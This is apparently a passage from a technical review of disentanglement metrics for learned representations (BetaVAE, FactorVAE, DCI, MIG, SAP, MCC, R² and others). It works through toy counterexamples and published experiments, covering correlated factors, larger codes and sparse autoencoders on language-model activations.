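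A linear classifier can do this. Let d be the typical difference in a dimension whose factor varies. The classifier can rate each encoded factor at minus the difference in its dimension, rate rotation at a constant −d/2, and pick the factor with the highest rating. When size is fixed, size gets 0, the two positions get −d and rotation gets −d/2, so the classifier picks size. When rotation is fixed, the other three factors all get −d, so it picks rotation.

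Kim and Mnih found this failure in a trained model. Their β-VAE on dSprites used three dimensions for position and size and ignored rotation, but still scored 100 per cent (they left shape out of the calculation). The score also rose the longer they trained the classifier.

Their own FactorVAE score avoids the problem. When rotation is fixed, the least variable dimension is one of the three active dimensions, each of which the classifier has already assigned to another factor. The classifier therefore gets rotation wrong every time, and the score is 0.75.

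### High for every good code, low for every bad one

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* turns such cases into a general test. A score should be high for every code that has the property it measures, and low for every code that lacks it. The paper judges the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and DCI-D by modularity, and SAP and MIG by compactness. Only MIG meets both requirements, and the other four scores fail both:

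| Score | Has the property but scores low | Lacks the property but scores high |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | several factors missing | each dimension copies one of two factors at random: 0.997 |
| FactorVAE score | several factors missing | three similar weighted sums: 1 |
| DCI-D | 80% of each dimension's importance on one factor, 2% on each of ten others: 0.60 | one clean dimension, one weak and slightly mixed: 0.96 |
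| SAP | each dimension is a factor raised to the 15th power: 0.32 | an extra dimension adds high powers of two factors |

The FactorVAE example is the most striking. Take three independent, normally distributed factors with variance 1, and the code

c1 = 0.5v1 + 0.4v2 + 0.5v3
c2 = 0.4v1 + 0.5v2 + 0.5v3
c3 = 0.4v1 + 0.4v2 + 0.6v3.

Every dimension mixes all three factors, and any two dimensions have a correlation of about 0.98, so the encoder outputs nearly the same number three times. The variance of c1 is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.66. Fixing v1 removes 0.25 and leaves 0.41, which is 62 per cent of the original. The other entries follow in the same way:

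| Fixed factor | Variance left in c1 | In c2 | In c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 62% | 76% | 76% |
| v2 | 76% | 62% | 76% |
| v3 | 62% | 62% | 47% |

The least variable dimension is c1 when we fix v1, c2 when we fix v2 and c3 when we fix v3, so the classifier is always right and the score is 1. The score depends only on which dimension varies least, not on how much less it varies than the others or how much variance it still has. SAP, which depends on the size of the gap between the best dimension and the second best, gives this code 0.14.

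The case against DCI-D is weaker. In the example that scores 0.96, the mixed dimension has less than a tenth of the total importance, so the code hardly encodes the second factor. Eastwood and Williams report informativeness separately, and that score would show the loss. In the example that scores 0.60, a fifth of each dimension's importance goes to the wrong factors, and one could reasonably call that a moderate fault.

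MIG's success is also limited to compactness, the only property the paper tests it for. It still gives a perfect score to code C, which encodes both factors in one dimension. The proof assumes exact values of mutual information, which nobody has for a trained code.

The paper proposes a score of its own, 3CharM, which Carbonneau and colleagues call DCIMIG. To compare it with the others, the paper uses two factors of 1 bit each and three dimensions. Two dimensions each carry ε bits about their own factor, and a shared dimension carries ε₁ bits about each factor. The paper's formulas give:

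| ε | ε₁ | MIG | DCI-D | 3CharM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

MIG is the same whether the factors sit mostly in separate dimensions or mostly in the shared one. 3CharM stays high in the last row because it requires only one good dimension per factor, and the other dimensions don't affect it. The metric suits someone who plans to pick out the good dimensions, but not someone who will use the whole code.

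### Damaging a perfect code step by step

Carbonneau and colleagues started from a perfect code and damaged it gradually, because extreme cases do not show how a score behaves in between. They drew 20,000 sets of values for eight independent factors, uniformly between 0 and 1, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

In the noise test, each dimension was (1 − α) times its factor plus α times random noise, with α rising from 0 to 1. Explicitness should fall, but modularity and compactness should not, because each dimension still responds to only one factor. The information-based scores fell quickly. Carbonneau and colleagues attribute this to binning, because noise pushes values into neighbouring bins. But MIG would fall even if mutual information were estimated perfectly. At α = 0.5, a dimension carries at most 0.72 bits about its factor, while a factor sorted into ten bins has an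 entropy of 3.32 bits. MIG divides by that entropy, so it cannot exceed 0.22.

The BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI scores did better. But *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* repeated the test and found that the FactorVAE score collapsed soon after the halfway point. This is understandable because at α = 0.8, fixing a factor removes only 6 per cent of its dimension's variance, a smaller change than chance typically produces in the variance of a 64-image batch.

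With pure noise, every score should be near its minimum. DCI-D and DCI-C stayed above 0.3 with lasso, because the penalty removes some meaningless weights and leaves others, which then look like exclusive links between dimensions and factors. The Modularity score was also too high, because it doesn't correct for mutual information that arises by chance.

**Mixing.** Each dimension was (1 − α) times its own factor plus α times a neighbouring one. At α = 0.5, every dimension encodes two factors equally, yet the BetaVAE score was perfect because each factor affects a different pair of dimensions and the classifier learns the pairs. The FactorVAE score has a similar flaw. At α = 0.4, fixing a factor leaves 31 per cent of the variance in its main dimension and 69 per cent in the neighbour, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

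Carbonneau and colleagues treat the factors as fully recoverable throughout this test, but they are not recoverable at exactly 0.5, where raising every odd-numbered factor and lowering every even-numbered one by the same amount leaves all eight dimensions of the code unchanged. The BetaVAE score is therefore perfect for a code that mixes factors and loses information.

MIG and SAP have the opposite problem. They are already 0 when two dimensions share a factor equally, so they can't fall any further for worse representations. DCI-D still can. It is 1 − log₈ 2, or 0.67, when the importance in each row is split evenly between two of the eight factors, and it reaches 0 only when the split is even across all eight.

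**Copies.** To reduce compactness alone, Carbonneau and colleagues stored each factor in several of the eight dimensions. The first row is the code of four sine and cosine pairs on which lasso and random forests disagreed:

| Each factor stored as | FactorVAE score | DCI-D, forest | DCI-C, forest | DCI-C, lasso | SAP | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cosine and sine | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
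| two copies | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| four copies | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only DCI-C with random forests distinguishes two copies from four. Lasso makes every code look compact because it uses one copy and discards the others. SAP gives the sine and cosine 0.6 because its linear fit explains 61 per cent of the variance in the angle with the sine and none with the cosine. This gap wrongly suggests that one dimension dominates, when the cosine is just as necessary.

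**Nonlinear codes.** In this test each dimension was an increasingly curved but always rising function of one factor, so the code remained modular and compact and lost no information. SAP and the lasso version of informativeness fell, as expected of linear methods. Mutual information does not depend on the shape of the function, but the information-based scores also fell because they were estimated with equal-width bins. With the most curved function, 97 per cent of the values fall into the middle two of ten bins, so the estimated mutual information is about 1.1 of the factor's 3.3 bits, and a flawless code gets a MIG of 0.32.

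**Unmeasured factors.** In the last test, the code copied all eight factors, but the researchers supplied labels for only some of them. The scores should not have changed, because the code had not. Most stayed the same, but the Modularity score, MIG-sup, IRS and Z-max Variance fell. As implemented here, the Modularity score and MIG-sup treat a dimension that encodes an unlabelled factor as faulty.

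Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that DCI with random forests is the best all-round choice, although it was the slowest score they tested and needs careful tuning. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* objects more strongly to the tuning, because the result is highly sensitive to settings such as tree depth. The tests also cover only certain kinds of damage. In every code tested, a dimension that helps to reveal a factor also carries some information about it on its own.

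### Entanglement spread over several dimensions

Mahon and colleagues point out that a group of dimensions can encode a factor even when none of its members does so alone. Suppose colour and shape are independent coin flips. The first two dimensions copy them, and a third is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match (the operation called XOR):

| Colour | Shape | z1 | z2 | z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
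| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On its own, z3 gives no information about colour or shape, so its row in the relation matrix is all zeros, like that of a dead dimension. MIG, the FactorVAE score, the regression form of SAP and the mutual-information form of DCI-D are therefore all 1. But z3 changes whenever either factor changes, and z2 and z3 together determine the colour. IRS detects this fault and drops to 2/3, because each factor can move z3 across its full range while the other stays fixed.

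Mahon and colleagues propose two scores. Both first match each factor to a different dimension, choosing the matches that maximise the total mutual information.

- **Single-neuron classification (SNC)** is the accuracy with which the matched dimension alone predicts its factor, rescaled so that chance is 0.
- **Neuron knockout (NK)** is the accuracy of a neural network that predicts the factor from the whole code, minus its accuracy without the matched dimension. A large drop means the other dimensions hold little information about the factor.

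In the XOR example, SNC is 1, because z1 and z2 predict their factors perfectly. NK is 0, because the remaining two dimensions always determine the missing factor. So only NK detects this kind of entanglement.

Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, reached a similar conclusion from a different example. Their code contains a clean copy of the factors and a rotated copy. If there are many factors, each rotated dimension says little about any one of them, but together they repeat everything. Their score, UniBound, compares the best dimension for a factor with all the others taken together:

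UniBound = (1/K) Σⱼ max over i of [I(vⱼ; zᵢ) − I(vⱼ; z without zᵢ)]₊ / H(vⱼ),

where [·]₊ replaces negative values with 0. The XOR code scores 0, since z1 carries 1 bit about colour and so do z2 and z3 together. To test the score, Tokui and Sato took disentangled codes and injected entanglement into them, and UniBound responded as intended. However, it gives code C a perfect 1, just as MIG does, because the constant dimension adds nothing about either factor. It detects a factor encoded in several places, but not several factors encoded in one place.

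### When two factors share their best dimension

The matching step in SNC and NK also stops two factors from sharing a best dimension, which scores like SAP and MIG allow. To show why this matters, Mahon and colleagues use an example with blue and yellow squares and circles. The first dimension is 0 for a blue square, 1 for a yellow circle and random for the other two, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75 per cent accuracy. The second dimension is pure noise. If the second dimension then improves to predict shape with 70 per cent accuracy, Mahon and colleagues consider the new code better, because separating the factors now only requires removing shape from the first dimension.

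| | Second dimension is noise | Second dimension predicts shape |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SAP | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| SNC | 0.25 | 0.45 |

MIG and SAP fall because shape now has two informative dimensions instead of one. The fall is correct for measures of compactness, and misleading only if we use them to measure progress towards a fully disentangled code. Mahon and colleagues report that DCI also falls, but their DCI score is the average of DCI-D and DCI-C. If we fill the relation matrix with mutual information, DCI-D rises from 0 to 0.24, which is the correct direction, so the fall in the average comes entirely from DCI-C.

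### Scores derived from a definition

Counterexamples can refute a score but cannot show that it is sound, so Zhang and Sugiyama start with a logical definition and translate it into a score. Equality becomes a distance, "and" becomes addition, "for all" becomes an average or a maximum, and "there exists" becomes the smallest achievable value.

Take modularity for two factors and a code with components c1 and c2. The definition reads: there exist functions m1 and m2 such that, for all v1 and v2, c1 = m1(v1) and c2 = m2(v2). With squared distances and averages, the translation is

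q = min over m1 of average (c1 − m1(v1))² + min over m2 of average (c2 − m2(v2))².

The best m1(v1) is the mean of c1 over all values of v2, so the first term is the variance that remains in c1 after we fix v1. The second term is the variance that remains in c2 after we fix v2. In code A, no variance remains in either dimension, so q is 0. In code C, fixing v1 leaves the merged dimension 4v1 + v2 with the variance of v2, which is 1.25. The other dimension is constant and adds no variance, so q is 1.25.

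Zhang and Sugiyama prove that a score built in this way is 0 only if the code satisfies the definition. The reverse also holds unless the definition contains an "if … then". For example, a code keeps all the information if equal codes always imply equal factors. The score derived from that definition also penalises a code that multiplies every factor by 0.01, because such a code brings different observations close together, even though it loses no information.

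This guarantee rules out a perfect score for a bad code, a failure that affects many of the other scores. It doesn't determine how imperfect codes rank. Zhang and Sugiyama built several imperfect codes by hand from three factors and converted the results with e^(−q), so that 1 is perfect. Two versions of the score, both from the same definition, ranked two of these codes differently. A rotated code scored higher than a code with duplicated factors (0.80 to 0.67) when they measured spread by variance, but lower (0.22 to 0.24) when they used the radius of the smallest enclosing sphere.

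The scale of the code also matters. Code C gets e^(−1.25), or 0.29. If we divide the code by ten, it gets 0.99, although it is just as entangled. High values are therefore hard to interpret. One of the hand-built codes, a thorough nonlinear mixture of all three factors, got 0.96 with the variance version. VAEs trained on four image data sets got between 0.91 and 0.97.

The method also assumes that we know which component belongs to which factor. It gave only 0.74 to a perfect copy with its three factors in a different order, while MIG and DCI-D gave it 1.00. Whether a score is correct can also depend on how we group the dimensions. DCI-D gives 1.00 to the code ((y1, y2, y3), (y1, y2, y3), y3). Zhang and Sugiyama count this as a failure because the first two components each contain every factor, but the score is correct if we read the code as seven separate numbers, each carrying one factor.

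### Do trained codes cause the same failures?

A hand-built code can prove that a score fails in some cases, but not that it fails on the codes people compare. Kim and Mnih's β-VAE shows that the BetaVAE score does fail on such codes. For the other scores, the evidence is less direct. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* reports only that the scores correlated strongly on models of dSprites and Cars3D, which gives no sign that its counterexamples arise there. Zhang and Sugiyama say that their trained models cannot validate their scores, since nobody knows the correct answer for those models. Tokui and Sato found that UniBound sometimes disagreed with other scores on VAEs, which suggests that interactions between several dimensions matter in learned codes.

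Mahon and colleagues looked for both of the failures they describe, and they state in the 2024 journal version of their paper that similar situations occur in practice. They give direct evidence that two factors can share a best dimension. In a β-TCVAE trained on Shapes3D, for example, the same dimension carried the most information about both the size and the colour of the object. They show further cases on dSprites and MPI3D.

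For entanglement spread over several dimensions, they compared how accurately different predictors recovered the factors. These are the results for the β-VAE, in per cent:

| Data set | Matched dimension alone (SNC) | Linear classifier, whole code | Neural network, whole code | Drop without matched dimension (NK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 24.8 | 46.2 | 89.4 | 39.9 |
| Shapes3D | 19.9 | 79.0 | 99.8 | 8.0 |
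| MPI3D | 32.6 | 51.3 | 91.3 | 19.8 |

On Shapes3D, the network recovered nearly everything, and removing the dimension that was supposed to hold a factor lowered its score by only 8 points. The information must therefore be spread over several dimensions, though not necessarily as in the XOR example. An encoder could also store an angle as three cosines, measured from directions 120 degrees apart. One cosine leaves two possible angles, but any two cosines determine the angle. SNC would then be about a half at best and NK close to 0, although the code would still be modular.

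The older scores did not rate these models highly either. Across the three data sets, the β-VAE's MIG and SAP were at most about 0.10, and its DCI-D was between 0.42 and 0.57. Mahon and colleagues therefore show that trained codes contain the kind of structure that can mislead these scores, but not that this structure gave a badly entangled model a high score.

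## Do the scores still work when factors are correlated or the code is larger than the factor set?

Most tests of the scores, on both hand-built and trained codes, use independent factors and codes with only a few dimensions. These conditions make the scores look more reliable than they are, because real factors often depend on one another and many useful codes have far more dimensions.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) points out that a dimension that stores only a fruit's shape also reveals its probable colour, since bananas are rarely red. A score that treats all such information as mixing will penalise a perfect code.

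Joshi and colleagues give an example with stricter dependence. Current flows through a resistor, and sensors record the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature, R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), and Ohm's law gives V = IR. T and I therefore determine R and V, so the four factors have only two degrees of freedom. A code that stores just T and I loses no information, but a score based on four factors may count two as missing. A code that also stores V is also valid, and which code is better depends on the task.

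### MCC and R²

Joshi and colleagues focused on DCI-D and two scores from identifiability research, MCC and R². They reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear independent component analysis and causal representation learning, which tries to recover factors that influence one another. Of these, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI.

To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), we correlate every factor with every code dimension and take absolute values. We then match factors to dimensions one to one to make the total correlation as high as possible, and average the correlations of the matched pairs. The usual version measures how well a straight line fits each pair. Another version correlates ranks, so it also gives 1 when a dimension is a curved but always rising function of its factor.

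To compute R², we train a regression, usually linear, to predict each factor from the whole code. The score is the share of each factor's variance that the regression explains on new data, averaged over factors.

MCC and R² differ for the code that rotates independent size and brightness by 45 degrees. MCC tests whether each factor has its own dimension. Here each dimension has a correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so MCC is 0.71. R² is 1 because it tests only whether a linear rule can recover the factors, and a linear rule can undo the rotation.

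### Four properties a score should have

Joshi and colleagues separately varied the relationships between factors and the geometry of the encoder in their hand-built codes. The factors could be independent or correlated, or one factor could follow exactly from one other (as R does from T) or from several (as V does from I and R). The encoder could copy, bend or mix the factors, and the number of dimensions it had for each factor also varied. Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples.

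They want a score to have four properties:

1. It does not change when only the correlation between the factors changes.
2. It is perfect if the code contains every factor that can vary freely, and lower if one of them is missing.
3. It does not change when the encoder adds dimensions but recovers the factors equally well.
4. It is close to 0 for a random code.

No score has all four. These are their verdicts:

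| Property | MCC | R² | DCI-D | MIG | T-MEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaffected by correlation | no | yes | partly | no | partly |
| 2. Notices missing factors | no | partly | partly | no | no |
| 3. Unaffected by extra dimensions | no | no | no | no | no |
| 4. Near 0 for noise | no | yes | partly | partly | partly |

### Correlation can hide mixing

Suppose an encoder stores size + 0.5 × brightness in one dimension and 0.5 × size + brightness in the other. Both factors have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. From the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, each factor's correlation with its matched dimension, and so the MCC, is

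(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

With the same encoder, MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent, 0.94 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9. It rises because size and brightness become more alike, so any mixture of them resembles both. In the experiments, entangled codes reached an MCC of up to 0.97. Yao and colleagues write that such a mixed code gets the highest possible MCC, 1, but the formula reaches 1 only in the limit of perfect correlation.

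MIG, by contrast, scores a perfect copy too low when factors are correlated. With five or more factors, the score fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99. The correlation made each dimension informative about the other factors too, which narrowed the gap between the most informative dimension for each factor and the second most informative.

DCI-D separated copies from mixtures better than MCC did, but it fell almost to zero even when the mixing was moderate. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative because the mixed code still contains all the information. A low value seems correct for a measure of modularity, although it makes a mixed code hard to tell from a useless one.

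R² has the first property partly because it does not test for mixing. It is 1 for both the copy and any invertible linear mixture, however correlated the factors are. But if the code has lost a factor, R² depends on the correlation, because the regression can partly predict the missing factor from the others.

### Missing factors

MCC stayed at 1 when a code kept one of ten independent factors, because it averaged only over matched pairs. Dividing the summed correlations by the number of factors instead gives 0.1. R² fell roughly in proportion to the number of factors lost.

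The paper contradicts itself on DCI-D. Its opening figure describes the score as perfect even after nine of ten factors are lost, and a proposition proves that the score approaches 1 with unlimited data. But the caption of the detailed experiment describes a steady decline as factors disappear.

The explanation may lie in how the predictor's importances are scaled. The proof assumes that a missing factor has no importance in any dimension, so its column of the relation matrix is all zeros and doesn't affect the score. Many implementations instead make the importances for each factor add up to 1, as Mueller and colleagues did for language models. This spreads a missing factor's importance over dimensions unrelated to it. If a code keeps five of ten factors and the spread is even, each row contains one entry of 1 and five of 0.2, and DCI-D is 0.35. If the code keeps only one factor, DCI-D is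 0, whereas without this scaling it can be 1.

Joshi and colleagues also dropped redundant factors from the code. When one factor was the cube of another, dropping it barely changed R² or DCI-D, as it should. When the redundant factor depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, both scores fell as if the code had lost an independent factor. A strong enough predictor could in principle learn to multiply current by resistance, but the predictors in the study did not.

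Redundancy can also lower DCI-D when the code captures every factor. If one factor is the cube of another and the code copies both, a predictor built from decision trees can use either dimension to predict either factor, so the perfect code scores below 1.

### More dimensions than factors

Extra dimensions affected the scores in opposite ways, depending on the code. When an encoder represented each factor with several dimensions, the first two being a sine and a cosine, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten. It fell even though the factors were still fully recoverable, because MCC uses only one dimension for each factor. DCI-D stayed near 1 because no dimension carried more than one factor.

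DCI-D failed on linear mixtures, in which every dimension combined all the factors. The score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the code was just as entangled. This is probably because a larger code includes some random mixtures that consist mostly of one factor. The predictor can use only those, much as boosted trees did with the 1,000-dimensional codes that Cao and colleagues studied.

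R² fell sharply on a code that stored each factor as a curved function and added extra dimensions of nonlinear mixtures, yet the paper's opening figure lists R² as robust to extra dimensions. Only plain rescaled copies of the factors left every score unchanged.

### How noise can score well

Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for codes of random numbers unrelated to the factors. The codes had as many dimensions as there were factors, and half as many as there were samples.

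Chance correlations explain why the value is above zero. In a sample of n observations, the correlation between two unrelated variables typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. MCC does not use a typical correlation, because it looks for the best match for each factor among all m dimensions. The largest of m such chance values is roughly √(2 log m) times as big as a typical one, using the natural logarithm. For noise, MCC should therefore be about

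√(2 log m / n).

With 300 labelled examples and 4,096 dimensions, the size of the activations in some language models, this gives 0.24. An MCC of 0.3 would then mean very little, while 0.9 would still be strong evidence.

But the formula does not account for the 0.83. The paper's table lists a predicted value of 0.48 at that ratio, which is what the formula gives for 10 dimensions and 20 samples. For 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the same ratio, the formula gives only 0.11. Joshi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a loose approximation and to heavier tails in small samples. These effects seem too small to explain it, because with 20 samples the best of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.4. The formula also conflicts with their rule that MCC is unreliable when m/n exceeds about 0.1, since the formula's value depends much more on n than on m.

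They also recommend a safer check, which is to compute the score for a random code with the same numbers of dimensions, factors and samples. R² stayed near 0 in this test because it measures predictions on new data. DCI-D rose moderately when there were few samples.

The experiments leave out trained encoders, discrete factors (such as the kind of fruit) and encoders whose output is partly random.

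### A definition for dependent factors

Almudévar and Ortega change the definition so that dependence between factors no longer counts as mixing. Suppose dimension zⱼ is meant to represent factor yᵢ. They ask for four things:

- **Factors-invariance.** Once we know yᵢ, zⱼ tells us nothing more about the other factors.
- **Nuisances-invariance.** Once we know yᵢ, zⱼ tells us nothing about irrelevant features of the image, such as shadows.
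- **Representations-invariance.** Once we know zⱼ, the rest of the code tells us nothing more about yᵢ.
- **Explicitness.** The whole code contains all the information about yᵢ that the image does.

The words "once we know" solve the fruit problem. A dimension that stores shape gives some information about colour, but it adds nothing more if we already know the fruit is banana-shaped.

They combine the four requirements into two. A dimension is minimal if it contains information only about its factor, which guarantees the first two properties. It is sufficient if it contains all the information about its factor, which is equivalent to the last two. The corresponding scores are

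minimality = I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(zⱼ; x) and sufficiency = I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(yᵢ; x),

where x is the image and I is mutual information. After sorting the values into bins, they replace the denominators with the entropies of zⱼ and yᵢ. For the whole code, they take each dimension's highest minimality and each factor's highest sufficiency, and average them.

On the toy codes, minimality behaves like a measure of modularity, and sufficiency like a measure of compactness. Code B, which splits v1 into two bits, scores 1 for minimality and 0.75 for sufficiency. Code C, which merges both factors, scores 0.5 for minimality and 1 for sufficiency if we leave out its constant dimension. The XOR code has a third dimension that records whether colour and shape differ. This dimension contains 1 bit of information but none about either factor alone, so it lowers the code's minimality to 2/3, although the code's MIG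 is still 1.

To see the effect of dependence, we can return to the two coin flips that agree 90 per cent of the time and compare them with independent flips. One code copies the flips, and another stores their sum in both dimensions:

| Score | Copy, independent | Copy, 90% agreement | Sum, independent | Sum, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| DCI-D, from mutual information | 1 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
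| MCC | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Minimality | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

MIG and this form of DCI-D wrongly penalise the copy when the flips agree. DCI-D computed from a trained predictor can avoid this, since the predictor can predict each factor from the matching dimension alone. Minimality and sufficiency correctly stay at 1 for the copy, but they rise with dependence for the sum, as MCC does.

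Joshi and colleagues would call that rise a false positive. Almudévar and Ortega want it, arguing that when the factors are strongly dependent, most of the information in a mixed dimension is about its own factor. Both positions are reasonable, depending on the purpose. The rise is acceptable for judging what a dimension reveals about data like the sample, but not for judging whether the encoder will keep the factors apart when the correlation changes, because the same encoder will then score much lower.

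### Testing minimality and sufficiency

In their first experiment, Almudévar and Ortega built codes from four factors with five values each, and varied how dependent the factors were and how much the code mixed them. Only minimality and sufficiency behaved as they wanted throughout. MIG, SAP, DCI-D and DCI-C fell short of 1 even for a perfect code with independent factors. The FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP and the Modularity score never reached their maximum under the strongest dependence. That last result means little, because Almudévar and Ortega's formula makes all four factors identical at that extreme, so the perfect code and the fully mixed one are identical too.

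In the second experiment, they added irrelevant variation to each dimension, and only minimality fell. But minimality cannot distinguish irrelevant variation from a real factor that nobody has labelled, so it penalises both.

They also trained 36 encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D, then kept the encoders fixed while varying how strongly the factors depended on one another in the evaluation data. As dependence grew, sufficiency kept a strong rank correlation with a random forest's accuracy at predicting a factor from a single dimension, while the correlations for the other scores dropped sharply. Minimality had a similarly stable relation to IRS. These comparisons are partly circular, because sufficiency already measures how much the best single dimension reveals about a factor, and both minimality and IRS measure whether anything else affects a dimension.

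The circuit is still a problem for this definition. A code that stores T and I has a sufficiency of 1 for temperature, resistance and current, but a lower sufficiency for voltage, because the two dimensions determine V only together.

### Factors that cause one another

Yao and colleagues show how causal links mislead R² when we use it to check what one part of a code measures. Suppose z₂ = a·z₁ + e, where e is independent noise, and a dimension copies z₁ exactly. The R² for predicting z₂ from that dimension is

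a²·Var(z₁) / (a²·Var(z₁) + Var(e)).

If the noise is small, this is close to 1, even though the encoder does not use z₂. In their words, R² measures "predictability, not … identifiability".

They tested this with simulated data in which z₁ influences z₂ and z₃, and a representation that should measure only z₁. They compared a fully trained model, a model stopped after 51 training steps, and a copy of the fully trained model with small amounts of z₂ and z₃ mixed in. T-MEX counts how often statistical tests contradict the expected pattern, so a lower score is better.

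| Representation | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ | T-MEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Barely trained | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Deliberately mixed | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

Even a perfect copy of z₁ would produce the fully trained model's R² values of 0.75 and 0.80, because z₁ explains that much of the other two factors, so these values are not evidence of contamination. Mixing in z₂ and z₃ lowered the R² for both. T-MEX gave the right order because its tests take the other factors into account.

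This method fails when one factor follows exactly from the others. If we know current and resistance, voltage is fixed, so no test can show that a dimension measures it. T-MEX would count an error against a dimension that copies the voltage perfectly.

Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, chose not to use IRS where one factor causes another. In one of their data sets, the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow. They argue that changing a cause must also change the representation of its effect, so a model that learned the physics correctly would score worse on IRS. They did use IRS on another data set, where the background scene restricts which objects can appear but the factors do not cause one another.

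Their argument is inconclusive. IRS holds fixed the factor that a dimension encodes while the others change, so a dimension that matched the shadow's length exactly would not change. But their caution is reasonable in practice, because few of the pendulum pictures show the same shadow with the light in a different position.

Ong and colleagues also expected their model to score poorly on MIG, because it represents causal dependence and MIG gives higher scores for independence. Their model scored 0.015 on images of flowing water. But a supervised model that also represents causal links scored 0.770 on the same images, so dependence between factors cannot fully explain the low score.

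Changing the distribution of the factors can also make two measures of success disagree. Kulkarni, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *ROPES*, recovered the joint angles of a simulated robot arm from pictures, first with independent joints and then with causally linked ones. For the sixth joint, the correlation between the recovered and true angles fell from 0.884 to 0.756, but the mean squared error also fell, from 0.080 to 0.070. The angle probably varied less in the linked data, so a less accurate code made smaller errors. Kulkarni and colleagues cite the lower errors as a sign that causal links generally improved performance, but the lower correlation for this joint suggests the opposite.

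### Codes from language models

Interpretability research on language models combines all of these difficulties. A model's activations can have thousands of dimensions, and the code of a sparse autoencoder is even longer. Researchers usually have labels for only a few concepts, and sometimes for only a few hundred examples. These concepts also tend to occur together in real text.

Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar so that they could control the correlation between four concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders on these sentences, varying how often concepts such as positive sentiment and science occurred together. They varied this only in the training data and scored the codes on a separate set of 1,007 sentences. A change in MCC therefore reflects what the autoencoder learned rather than the inflation that correlated test data can cause.

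Linear classifiers trained on the labels had the highest MCC until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9, although their MCC began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5. One type of sparse autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, kept a steady MCC even when the concepts always occurred together.

Chance matches probably affected these MCC values only slightly. With a 10,000-dimensional code and 1,007 sentences, the formula for noise gives an MCC of about 0.14. Mueller and colleagues also scored an untrained sparse autoencoder, which provides a direct baseline.

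The autoencoders' high DCI-D values are harder to interpret because their codes have far more dimensions than there are concepts, and Joshi and colleagues saw DCI-D rise for entangled codes in that condition. Code length is unlikely to be the only cause, since the models' original activations also had many more dimensions than there were concepts, but their DCI-D was lower. To separate the effect of length from other causes, one could compute DCI-D for random linear mixtures of the activations with as many dimensions as the autoencoder's code.

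## Does a high score predict anything useful, and which score should be used?

A score with known faults could still be useful if it predicted a practical benefit. Early advocates promised that disentangled codes would make later tasks easier, reduce the number of labelled examples needed and work for new combinations of factors. To test these promises, researchers train many encoders, score each one and check whether higher-scoring encoders do better on some task.

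### Predicting the factors from the code

Locatello and colleagues chose the simplest task, predicting every factor from the code. For each trained model, they fitted logistic regression and gradient boosted trees on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled images. They measured the average accuracy over all factors on 10,000 further images.

On dSprites and its variants, models with higher scores tended to have higher accuracy, except under the Modularity score. This pattern held to some degree on Shapes3D but was weaker or absent on other data sets, such as Cars3D.

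Even where it exists, this correlation doesn't show that separating the factors helps. Locatello and colleagues caution that some scores may partly measure informativeness. If an encoder discards an object's size, for example, no dimension carries information about size, so MIG's gap for size is 0 and a classifier can only guess it. MIG and accuracy both fall because information was lost, not because factors were mixed. DCI-D is also linked to the outcome because it is computed from the same kind of boosted trees used as one of the two classifiers.

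To test whether higher-scoring codes need fewer labels, Locatello and colleagues divided each model's accuracy with 100 examples by its accuracy with 10,000. A model that improves from 60 to 80 per cent has a ratio of 0.75. Models with higher scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The main exception was Shapes3D, where models with a high DCI-D or MIG had higher ratios when boosted trees were trained on the code. Trees split on one dimension at a time, which probably explains why they benefit from codes that give each factor its own dimension.

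The ratio can mislead because a model whose accuracy stays at 30 per cent gets a perfect 1. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios for this reason. Locatello and colleagues also point out that few of their models were well disentangled, so better disentangled codes might give a different result.

### Abstract reasoning

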